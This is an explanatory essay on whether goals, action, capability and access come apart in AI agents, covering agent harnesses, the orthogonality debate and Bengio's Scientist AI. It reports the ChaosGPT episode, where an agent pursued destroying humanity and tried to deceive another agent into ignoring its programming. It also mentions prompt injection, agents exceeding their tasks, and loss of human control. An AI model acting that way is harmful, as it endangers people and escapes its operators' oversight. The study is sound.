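# Goals, action and capability in AI systems: whether they come apart, and what independent action requires

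## What is meant by goals, action, capability and access

An AI agent is a computer system that works toward an outcome by acting in an environment, observing the results and acting again. Most agents in use in 2026 are built around a large language model, a neural network trained first on a vast body of text to continue a passage and then to be an assistant. Other software connects the model's output to files, websites, programs and message channels, so that when the model writes a request to run a command, the software runs it.

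Debates about what an AI system might do on its own often conflate four questions, namely whether it has goals, whether it acts on them, whether it is skilled enough to succeed, and whether anyone has given it access to the means it needs. A chess program pursues checkmate with great skill but can't affect anything outside the board. It may always be possible to have some of these properties without the others, or more capable systems may tend to have all four. Which is true matters for judging whether a system could ever act independently of the people who run it.

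The word "agent" does little to clarify these terms, because people use it in different ways. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, recalls that the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned in 1995 that it might become a "noise term". Bent proposes minimum conditions: an agent has a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, works toward goals (its own or someone else's) through several planned steps, and keeps track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Under these conditions, a basic chatbot is not an agent because it has too little effect on its environment. Engineers mostly use the word more simply, for a model run in a loop that lets it choose actions, see the results and continue.

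### Goals and thought-like states

A goal is an outcome that a system steers toward across varied circumstances, whoever set it. The test is whether attributing the goal to the system helps predict or explain its behaviour, an approach Dung takes in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A pocket calculator has no goals because it doesn't seek out any state or defend one against disturbance. A chess engine has several, since "it is after the queen" helps predict its next move.

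Dung also describes a more demanding form, which psychologists call goal-directed control. A goal-directed system stores separately how much each outcome is worth and which actions lead to which outcomes. It rates an action *a* by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome *o* by its probability given the action and adding up the results, Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*), then takes the action with the highest total. A habitual system stores only a learned value for each action in each situation. The two may behave alike for a long time, but they differ when an outcome loses its worth. The goal-directed system changes its behavior at once, while the habitual system continues until new experience has lowered the action's learned value. Experimenters test for this difference in animals by spoiling a reward and watching whether the animal keeps working for it.

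The stored worth of an outcome is a simple example of a thought-like state, meaning an internal state that works as a belief, plan or want does, whether or not it is conscious. Steering does not always require such a state. Bacteria reliably avoid noxious substances, which is enough for a goal in the behavioural sense, whether or not they plan. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, treat the "beliefs" and "goals" of language models as interpretations of operations over large arrays of numbers. This is a good reason not to infer an inner want from fluent talk about wanting, but it is a weaker objection to the behavioural definition, which requires only that the interpretation predict what the system does.

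An assigned goal comes from a user, a developer or a test, rather than from the system itself. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. An agent told to file an expense claim may acquire the instrumental goal of finding out the company's limit on hotel rates, even though nobody mentioned the limit.

### Capability, propensity and access

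Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions when it tries, or when someone makes it try. Propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to do otherwise. A model that could write a working computer virus but almost always declines to has the capability without the propensity. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. A chess grandmaster playing carelessly shows less goal-directedness than a beginner who is trying hard.

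Access means the tools, permissions, accounts, money and connections through which a system can affect the world. Some authors call these "affordances". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the European Union's code of practice makes a similar division, requiring developers to examine a model's propensities and affordances as sources of risk in addition to its capabilities.

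Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them. The two might forecast equally well, but only the second can lose a client's money without the client doing anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat an agent's efficacy, its power to change its surroundings, as depending on both what it can do and where it is deployed. The same underlying model can therefore have very different profiles in different deployments.

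Writers disagree about how direct an effect must be to count as action. Dung holds that a language model that only returns text has no efficacy, because a person must carry out whatever the text recommends. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the 2022 chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 of 5, above the Go-playing program AlphaGo at level 1, because the chatbot influences what people think and decide, while AlphaGo's moves stay on a simulated board. Persuasion is a real way to cause effects, so it seems best to count both direct effects and effects through people as action, and to note when a person has to carry out the effect.

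### Autonomy and independence

Autonomy means working without step-by-step human direction, possibly toward an assigned goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it from A.0, where a system acts only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. A Waymo robotaxi is at A.4. It chooses its route and reacts to traffic by itself, but a passenger chooses the destination and a company maintains the car and monitors it remotely, so it would be odd to call the car independent.

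An independent system, as distinct from an autonomous one, must pursue a goal that its operators did not set or would not endorse, and must be able to continue without their support. The older literature blurs this distinction. *Active Inference* (2026) describes a definition of AI agency that researchers inherited, in which autonomy means "independence of execution", or simply carrying out a task unaided. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to the distinction by treating autonomy as dependent on self-directedness, which includes generating one's own goals, as well as on self-sufficiency and the setting.

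A system might meet one requirement and fail the other. In 2026 agents went beyond their assigned tasks in several incidents, one of which involved many agents acting together, but this leaves open whether any of them could have carried on without support. Gardner and Baulin reserve the word "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which they think only living organisms do. Their standard is stricter than independence requires, since a system might buy or steal its upkeep instead of producing it, but it draws attention to self-maintenance, which people usually leave out when they call a system "autonomous".

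### Three senses of "separable"

Goals and capability differ in meaning, and so do capability and access, but a difference in meaning doesn't show that one thing can exist without the other. "Has three equal sides" and "has three equal angles" differ in meaning, yet any triangle on a flat surface that has one property also has the other. A further question is whether things that can exist apart often do, since they may still go together nearly always. Some tall people have small feet, but a coach who picks players for height will mostly get players with large feet. For AI, this further question is whether goals, action, capability and access vary independently in the systems that companies actually train.

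Dung treats goal-directedness as basic, because planning and acting for reasons make no sense without a goal. A robot that picked its movements at random might move unaided and knock things over, but its activity would have no systematic purpose. Dung's other dimensions are autonomy, efficacy, planning, and acting for reasons, and a system could in principle score high on any of these and low on the rest.

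People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, keep their goals and their ability to plan while losing nearly all power to act directly. So, at least in humans, goals and thought can exist without much means of action. Dung expects the ability to make coherent long-term plans to rise strongly with general intelligence, which is compatible with all of Dung's claims about what these terms mean.

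Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, argue more broadly that agency and intelligence vary together. In their account, acting produces feedback, which corrects expectations and so improves problem-solving, and this is why agency and intelligence had to evolve together. They see something similar in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. Their argument is about how intelligence arises, and it does not show that a finished system must have both agency and intelligence. They mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as an AI achievement that people do not usually regard as an agent.

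An argument about separation in one sense therefore does not settle the others. A coherent description of a brilliant system with a trivial goal does not show which goals training tends to produce. Similarly, evidence that better models also plan further ahead does not show that engineers could never build a skilled model that plans nothing. Capability without a goal is also a different kind of separation from a goal without capability, and we can infer little about one from evidence for the other.

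### How a language model becomes an agent

A trained language model only takes in text, produces more text and stops. A program that engineers now call the harness turns it into an agent. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes the cycle that this program repeats. The harness assembles an input from standing instructions, stored notes and a record of what has happened. The model continues the text, often starting with some reasoning, its chain of thought, before writing either a reply or a request to use a tool. The harness checks the request against its permissions, carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces no tool request, a person interrupts, or the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

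Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of the company's Claude model handling an expense claim. Claude reads photographs of receipts, extracts the amounts, sorts them into categories and submits them. If the system flags a hotel bill as too high, Claude may notice it does not know the limit and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. Without tools, Claude could still read a receipt but could not file it.

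Different people supply the parts. The model's developer supplies the network, including its skills and any dispositions left by training. The harness may come from the same developer, another company or an open-source project. The organisation that deploys the agent decides which tools it gets, which passwords those tools use and which files they can reach. The user sets the task and, in Anthropic's products, can choose to always allow, require approval for or block each type of action. A stranger may also supply a goal through an attack called prompt injection, by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. A vulnerable model follows those instructions.

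Memory is also largely outside the model. The harness keeps the record between calls and replaces older parts with a summary when the record grows too long for the model to take in. Liu's list of common failures in long-running agents includes losing the task's state and continuing after the operator's intentions have changed. Whether an agent keeps to its goal therefore depends partly on how the harness manages the record, which a test of the model alone may miss.

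Capability also depends on the harness. Liu cites a result on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in which GPT-3.5 went from 48.1% to 95.1% correct when researchers ran it in a loop that let it revise its work. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored lower than this when it answered without examples or a loop. GPT-3.5's network did not change, so we can't fully describe what "the model" can do without specifying the harness it ran in.

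### Four systems compared

A thermostat is a common problem case for definitions of agency. It keeps a room near a set temperature, so it has a goal in a minimal behavioural sense, and Gardner and Baulin note that some broad formal definitions count it as an agent. Bent's conditions exclude it because it does not plan. AlphaFold, by contrast, is highly capable, but it returns a prediction and leaves people to act on it. Training reduced its errors, so one could loosely call accuracy its goal, as Dung does for language models that predict text. In use, however, AlphaFold does not steer anything in the world toward an outcome.

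ChaosGPT had the most alarming goal of the four. An anonymous user created it in April 2023 by modifying Auto-GPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the modified program ran on GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files, execute code and exchange messages with other GPT agents. The user described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it aims that included destroying humanity, dominating the world and attaining immortality.

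Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961 and planned to attract followers by posting about it. It enlisted a second agent, also running on GPT-3.5, which answered that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive that agent into ignoring its programming. When that failed, it went back to searching. Its only effect on the world was two posts on a Twitter account with 19 followers.

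| | Thermostat | Protein-structure predictor | ChaosGPT (2023) | Frontier agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Thin; assigned by whoever turns the dial | None that it steers toward in use | Assigned by its user | Mostly assigned; forms its own sub-goals |
| **Thought-like state** | A temperature reading, hardly a belief | Perhaps belief-like representations of molecules; no plan or want | Wrote out plans; unclear what lay behind them | Makes and revises plans; what lies behind them is in dispute |
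| **Action** | Switches heating on and off | None beyond returning a prediction | Searches, messages to another agent, two posts | Runs code, edits files, submits forms, sends messages |
| **Capability** | One trivial task | Very high in one field | Low | High across many fields |
| **Access** | One switch | None of its own | Web, files, code execution, a Twitter account | Whatever its operators connect |

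ChaosGPT shows that an AI system can have a goal and act on it with very little capability. It also shows how easily a model's goal can change. People ordinarily used Auto-GPT to develop business ideas, but a few lines of text were enough to redirect it. Two agents running on the same model also took opposite stances toward the mission. Why the mission failed is less clear. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* observed at the time that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons, so the episode cannot show what it would have achieved with only one of them.

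The episode dates from the first months of language-model agents, which struggled with long plans and repeated their mistakes. Liu recalls that on GAIA, a test of everyday questions that require web browsing and other tools, an early GPT-4 system with plugins answered 15% correctly, while humans answered 92% correctly. On WebArena's simulated websites, the best GPT-4 agent completed about 14% of tasks, while humans completed 78%.

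METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress since then with the "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of 36 seconds. In February 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 14 and a half hours, or about one hour if it must succeed four times in five. METR revised its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible correction would remove a gap of more than a thousandfold. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the 2026 revision, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, up from three times a year before 2024.

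Agents have gained more access as well as more skill, as companies connect them to mail, calendars, code and internal systems. The source of their goals has changed much less. Chai and Railton, who updated their paper in July 2026, still find that humans specify most agents' goals and that the agents have discretion only over sub-goals and plans.

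## Philosophical arguments about thinking, wanting and acting

Philosophers argued over whether thought alone can lead to action long before computers existed. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that beliefs, even beliefs about what it would be good to do, never move anyone to act without a desire. For example, believing there is coffee in the cupboard leads a person to open it only if they also want coffee.

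Others hold that some judgements motivate people without any separate desire. On this view, a person who really knows that they ought to keep a promise is already moved to keep it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, connect this view with Immanuel Kant, who expected more rational beings to see more clearly what is moral and to be more strongly motivated to do it. The standard difficulty is weakness of will, since people often seem to know what is right but don't even try to do it.

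A machine could reason very well without having been given an aim. If Hume is right, it could work out that a bridge is about to collapse and that a phone call would save the people on it, and still not call, because the conclusion would only add to its beliefs. If some judgements motivate by themselves, the machine might conclude that it ought to call and thereby acquire a goal that no one assigned. Today's language models don't fit the example neatly, because training leaves them with strong tendencies to continue text and answer requests, which a Humean could count as desires of a kind.

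Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three conditions that would have to hold for a machine to reason its way to good conduct: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three, and Häggström, who is sceptical, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The third condition is especially strong. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, takes seriously the idea that machines might discover moral truths much as they discover mathematical ones, but points out that a free agent can recognise an obligation and still break it.

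### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we can infer very little about a machine's goals from its intelligence. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not wisdom or good judgement about which ends are worth having.

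The main argument is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A chess program that looks ahead for checkmate could, with one change to its scoring, look for the quickest way to lose its queen, using the same skill. Bostrom's examples are machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi, or to maximise the number of paperclips. Bostrom thinks these machines seem absurd to us because we judge by human minds, which form a tight cluster among all possible minds. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by pointing to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no one could build in practice but that would pursue any reward its designer specified. Armstrong argues that physically possible agents could have essentially arbitrary goals too.

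The word "almost" is needed because there are some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. The system also needs some processing power to connect a goal to its decisions. And an intelligent machine that urgently wants to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume's view, though that view would support it by blocking the objection that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs, which in turn bring certain motives. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. An extremely intelligent agent might also never acquire those beliefs, perhaps because it lacks some faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Or it might work so differently from a human that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire. Bostrom borrows the philosopher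 Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, which is enough for Bostrom's argument.

The thesis concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending this modest claim and then reasoning as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom is mostly careful on this point, and notes that the thesis does not imply that it is easy to give a machine a chosen goal. But he also says that a machine with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That was plausible when people imagined engineers writing goals by hand. But language models learn from human writing and, as Sekatskaya notes, may absorb human moral habits from it, so it is no longer obvious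 that a single-minded paperclip maximiser would be easier to make.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom defines it, but object to an argument that others build on it. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens human existence. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. A machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. General intelligence lets people reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine that surpassed people in everything should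 be able to do this too.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo. Writers on AI risk suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. To think of such things, it must already be able to reason about much more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would then never consider that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it is better to keep a promise than to break it. They see no principled way to separate the thoughts it could have from those it couldn't.

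Häggström answers that the program could consider all of these thoughts without concluding that they are true. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program cares only about winning at Go, then by its standards a "better" outcome is one with more wins, and the claim that keeping promises is better, all else being equal, is false. The same reasoning explains why an agent would usually keep its final goal. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead must compare the two goals by the standard it already has, which is the number of paperclips, and switching would usually mean fewer of them.

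Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and guarantees 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would secure more paperclips. Bostrom gives milder cases, such as an agent that makes promise-keeping a final goal and lets others verify this so that they will trust it in a deal.

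Häggström has the stronger argument in this exchange, though he admits that it is somewhat circular. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to the army's general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But their general still wants to win the war, so he is revising instrumental goals, which Bostrom and Häggström both expect of any intelligent agent. The circularity is in Häggström's reply to the objection that a clever enough maximiser would see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. He replied that a machine which switched for that reason had never had paperclips as its final goal. This assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what is in dispute.

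Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures a machine's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds, but only on the goal that morality prescribes if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. The truth may also lie between these positions, with a limited number of goals on which the machine could settle. Developers would then need to start it near a good one.

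### Would a general intelligence keep its goal?

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues against the assumption that an AI's goals are stable. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it chooses how to pursue its goals, but philosophers since Kant have used the word for the capacity to choose the goals themselves. Most writers on the long-term future of AI think that a rational machine could not have this capacity, because it would judge any change of final goal by the goal it already had. Totschnig calls this the finality argument and objects that it treats what an agent wants as separate from what it believes about the world.

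An agent's beliefs affect what its goal means. Suppose a machine has turned all paper, and everyone who might use it, into paperclip-shaped objects. The machine might decide that these are not paperclips, since nobody could ever clip anything with them, and it would then stop well short of converting the universe. More exact wording would not remove the problem, since technical terms also rest on theories. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. Someone who received an old instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to decide whether to give up or to guess what its writer would have wanted if they had known better chemistry. A learning machine might face many such decisions, and Totschnig thinks we can't predict how it would make them.

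Totschnig also claims that beliefs affect whether an agent accepts a goal at all. A general intelligence would understand that goals get their force from values, so it would ask what value its assigned goal served and drop the goal if it found none. Totschnig says this would happen whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will.

The claim about meaning is more convincing than the claim about acceptance. It needs no special theory of motivation, and it describes how a machine could follow the words its makers gave it and still end up pursuing something they never intended. For the claim about acceptance, Totschnig needs the judgement "this goal is groundless" to weaken the goal. Whether a judgement can do that by itself is an old dispute, and Humeans deny it. A machine could understand that its goal has no justification and go on pursuing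 it, if nothing in the machine connected the lack of a justification with a loss of motive.

The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, accepts much of Totschnig's conclusion for more practical reasons. The finality argument describes a perfect reasoner, but no real machine can be one, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. A machine might therefore change its own goal by accident, by wrongly predicting the effects of an action. It might also change its goal on purpose, if it used shortcuts instead of always choosing the action with the highest expected score. Many AI systems do not maximise anything. In some traditions of AI research, a goal is a state that the system either reaches or does not, more like "enough paperclips" than "as many paperclips as possible".

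Dennis also doubts that an agent must be able to change its final goal to count as fully autonomous. A machine with the fixed final goal of serving humanity might make paperclips until there were enough, then take up and drop other projects for years. Many people would call that machine autonomous.

Bostrom warns against picturing machines as people, while Totschnig says that Bostrom pictures future general intelligence on the model of today's narrow programs. The philosopher Pär Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's paper, suspects that the whole discussion consists of people projecting images of themselves onto AI and arguing about which image is right. This is a fair warning about confident predictions, but it does not undermine the logical points, because whether a goal can be reinterpreted does not depend on whether the machine resembles us.

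### When a system has goals or acts at all

These arguments assume that a machine can have goals. The earlier definition of a goal rests on Daniel Dennett's test of whether treating a system as an agent with beliefs and desires helps predict what it does. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. Taking the physical stance means predicting the system from its parts and the laws of nature, which works for a falling stone but is not feasible for a chess engine. Dennett counts any system we can predict well from the intentional stance as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

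Some people find this test too lenient because it seems to make whether a system has goals depend on the observer. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) offers a way to keep the test without that consequence. Successful prediction from the intentional stance could be evidence of real agency inside the system, just as a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

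The theory of action that descends from the American philosopher Donald Davidson's work sets a stricter test than Dennett's. A movement counts as an action only if a suitable inner state, such as a desire together with a belief, causes it in the right way. A program that simply looked up a stored response for every situation it could meet would pass Dennett's test if the responses were good enough, but it would fail Davidson's because no belief or desire would produce its moves. The difference matters for agents that write out their reasoning before they act, because Davidson's test requires the stated reasons to have caused the action, while Dennett's requires only that they help us predict it. Finding out whether they caused it requires looking inside the model.

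Dung uses Dennett's test for minimal goals but a more demanding one for acting on reasons, which Dung calls intentionality. Dung proposes that a system qualifies if it has beliefs that it can combine with different motives and correct in the light of evidence, and if it can consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify. Dung also holds that none of these abilities requires consciousness, but grants that this is controversial.

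Dung's framework dates from when ChatGPT mostly just returned text. The table applies it to the expense-filing agent described earlier.

| Dimension | Less demanding form | More demanding form | The expense agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directedness** | Seeks certain states and restores them after a disturbance | Chooses actions by the worth of their expected outcomes | Meets the lower standard; the higher one is uncertain |
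| **Autonomy** | Starts its own behaviour | Also learns, and develops goals its designer did not give it | Waits for a request, then continues by itself; adapts within the task |
| **Efficacy** | Controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises | Acts on the physical world with no human help or monitoring | Submits real claims; the user's settings decide how much a person supervises |
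| **Planning** | Has learned that one step can be useful for a later one | Makes coherent plans over long periods | Looks up the hotel limit so that the claim will go through |
| **Intentionality** | Has beliefs it can recombine and correct, which is not enough alone | Also reflects on its reasons and endorses or rejects them | Corrects its account of the claim; can write about its reasons, which may or may not move it |

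The entry for goal-directedness is uncertain because behaviour alone can mislead. One could adapt the animal experiments in which researchers spoil a reward, and tell the agent halfway through the task that the employee has already received the money. An agent that weighed outcomes would stop, because filing the claim would no longer achieve anything. But an agent that had only learned to stop when someone reports a change of circumstances would also stop. A better test would leave the agent to discover the payment in the company's records.

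The expense agent's profile is almost the reverse of a simple animal's. Dung observes that all living things have some goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, while planning and intentionality require intelligence. The agent plans well and can discuss its reasons at length, but it does nothing until someone asks. A single scale from "tool" to "agent" would hide this difference, which is a good argument for having several dimensions.

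### Whether a borrowed goal can be a system's own

The expense agent's goal came from its user. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. The second claim doesn't fit modern systems well, because programmers can't foresee everything these systems do. Some people still defend the claim that machines originate nothing, at least when it comes to goals.

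In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that any goal an AI system sets for itself is a sub-goal of one that people set. One of Popa's examples is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn by itself to recognise warning signs, and may decide to overestimate the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear. But that decision makes sense only because the designers wanted people in distress to seek help. Animals, by contrast, have goals such as survival that no designer chose. Popa grants that AI systems can have a kind of agency, but concludes that moral responsibility for what they do stays with people.

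This is a reasonable view of responsibility, but a weaker account of where goals come from. Popa assumes that the designers' purposes reach the system intact. Sekatskaya points out that engineers write a language model's training procedure but not the resulting rules of behaviour, which take shape across billions of numerical settings as training reduces the model's errors. Training could therefore leave a model with a goal that people caused but no designer chose or wanted.

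It is also unclear how much origins matter, since nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that first shape their desires. Wheeler's *Autonomy* treats self-government as control, which doesn't require an agent to command every force that acts on it. A footballer, for example, can be in full control of a free kick that bends in the wind. Wheeler takes three aspects of control from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden: how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent rather than being designed from outside, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. Each is a matter of degree, and machines can have all three.

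Wheeler thinks that Boden's aspects fall short of full autonomy, which requires an agent to form a plan for its life and revise it as it learns. He admits that explaining what makes a plan the agent's own would need a theory of the self. One suggestion is that the self consists partly of the values and preferences by which an agent judges things, and that an autonomous agent can take on new ones in response to evidence. By that standard, someone else's goal could become a system's own if the system could judge it against its other values and reject it. The expense agent might question an instruction or refuse an improper one, but it does not normally assess whether filing expenses is worth doing.

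List's account of free will has weaker requirements. An entity has free will if it is an intentional agent, can sometimes choose between alternative actions, and controls what it does, in the sense that its beliefs and desires make the difference to its actions. A person who signs a contract in normal circumstances meets these conditions, but a sleepwalker does not. List rejects the demand that a free agent must also have controlled everything that formed its preferences, because no human being could meet it. On this view, a goal would not be disqualified just because it came from a user or from training. List thinks free will in AI is much less far-fetched than people tend to expect.

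List and Popa disagree less than they seem to, because they address different questions. The expense agent could choose freely, in List's sense, among ways of pursuing a goal while its designers and user remained responsible for the goal. Meeting List's conditions does not show that a system is independent, since it could meet all of them while faithfully serving its operators.

### Reasoning without starting

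An assistant that does nothing until someone writes to it seems to lack even a mouse's ability to start acting on its own. Sekatskaya, writing in November 2026, includes this ability among five requirements for full digital agency, along with self-preservation, a continuous psychology, responsiveness to reasons and a stable personality. Most publicly available language models clearly lack it. Sekatskaya's view is that they are passive because companies design them to answer requests, not because machines are incapable of starting actions.

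Sekatskaya's more general argument is that the link between reasoning and starting to act is an accident of evolution. Animals had to look for food and avoid predators long before any of them could think complicated thoughts, so every animal that can plan can also start acting by itself. Language models instead learned to reason first, from human text, and can analyse a problem in depth without being disposed to do anything about it. This is a strong argument that reasoning can exist without self-started action, because one real example is enough to show it.

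Sekatskaya also argues that the passivity is disappearing as companies place models in systems that run continuously, monitor their surroundings and plan over many steps. But an agent can start without a request and still not act on a goal of its own. If an operator sets an agent to check an inbox every hour and handle whatever has arrived, no one prompts each run, but the operator chose both the schedule and the task. Dung's minimal form of autonomy is similarly easy to satisfy, since video game characters move about without anyone prompting them. To begin a project that no schedule or instruction covered, an agent would need a lasting state that made one outcome matter more to it than another. Hume would have called that state a desire, and running a model continuously does not by itself provide one.

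## Arguments over whether capability brings goals with it

An AI system that reasons well but has no goals might stay that way however capable it becomes, or greater capability might tend to bring goals with it. Some who expect capability and goals to stay separate have proposed designs to keep them separate. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI could escape human control only if it had all three parts of agency mentioned earlier (intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances), so removing any one of them would prevent most of the ways people could lose control.

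They call a system goal-directed if, all else being equal, it prefers some states of its environment to others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A program that estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat has no such preference, but its developers would give it one if they weighted mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs. A language model trained only to predict text also has no goals in this sense, but further training usually gives it some. Even without that training, a user can describe a character with a goal and have the model write what the character would do.

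### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would keep the intelligence, leave out the goals and limit access to giving answers. It would have two parts. A world model produces theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. The system weights each theory *T* by how well it fits the data *D* and by how short it is:

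P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*) × 2<sup>−*L*(*T*)</sup>

Here *L*(*T*) is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down, so a theory that is one bit longer must fit the data twice as well to get the same weight. For a question *X*, the probability of an answer *Y* is the weighted average of what all the theories predict:

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and only one of them predicts that a new drug will be lethal. An ordinary neural network may settle on the other theory and confidently predict that the drug is safe, while Scientist AI would report a substantial risk.

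Several features of the design should keep the system from having goals. Every question has exactly one correct probability, so the system cannot pick an answer for its effects. It keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a lasting aim. It trains on fixed data, so nothing it causes in the world can change its score. Some predictions, however, affect whether they come true. If a trusted system predicted a run on a bank, customers would rush to withdraw their money, and if it predicted calm, they might not. Either forecast would turn out to be correct, so the system could in effect determine what happened. To help with such cases, users can ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that nobody will see the answer.

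The preference for short theories should also work against hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues calculate that ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing an aim would divide a theory's weight by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. This is persuasive about the theories, but a real Scientist AI would rely on a neural network that only approximates the ideal calculation, and a rule about the length of theories doesn't directly limit what the network learns in training. They respond that a network with limited computing power would lose accuracy elsewhere if it used any of that power for scheming, though they say the problem needs more research. It is also unclear whether the design can compete, because when they wrote, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on theories about narrow subjects, using networks much smaller than those of the leading companies.

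A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent without changing the network by repeatedly asking which action best serves some goal, carrying it out, and adding the result to the next question. An agent's harness does essentially the same thing. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to block any answer that is too likely to cause harm, and they think laws and treaties would also be necessary. Scientist AI is therefore designed as a component without goals, and whether the complete system has goals depends on the people who run it.

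### Agency in separate parts

In *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas divide agency into four parts: goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity. Situational awareness means understanding the circumstances, and implementation capacity is whatever puts a plan into effect, such as tools, money or employees. They accept that the four parts may be too intertwined to separate in a single mind, but argue that an agent can also exist with its parts cleanly separated. They point to everyday arrangements in which different people supply different parts.

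| Arrangement | Goals | Situational awareness | Planning | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client describes a problem to a coach and takes the advice | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| A doctor runs tests and the patient follows the treatment at home | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Patient |
| An employer orders a website | Employer | Employer for the choice of task, designer for the details | Designer, within the task | Designer |
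| A doctor acts on the wishes of a patient in a coma | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

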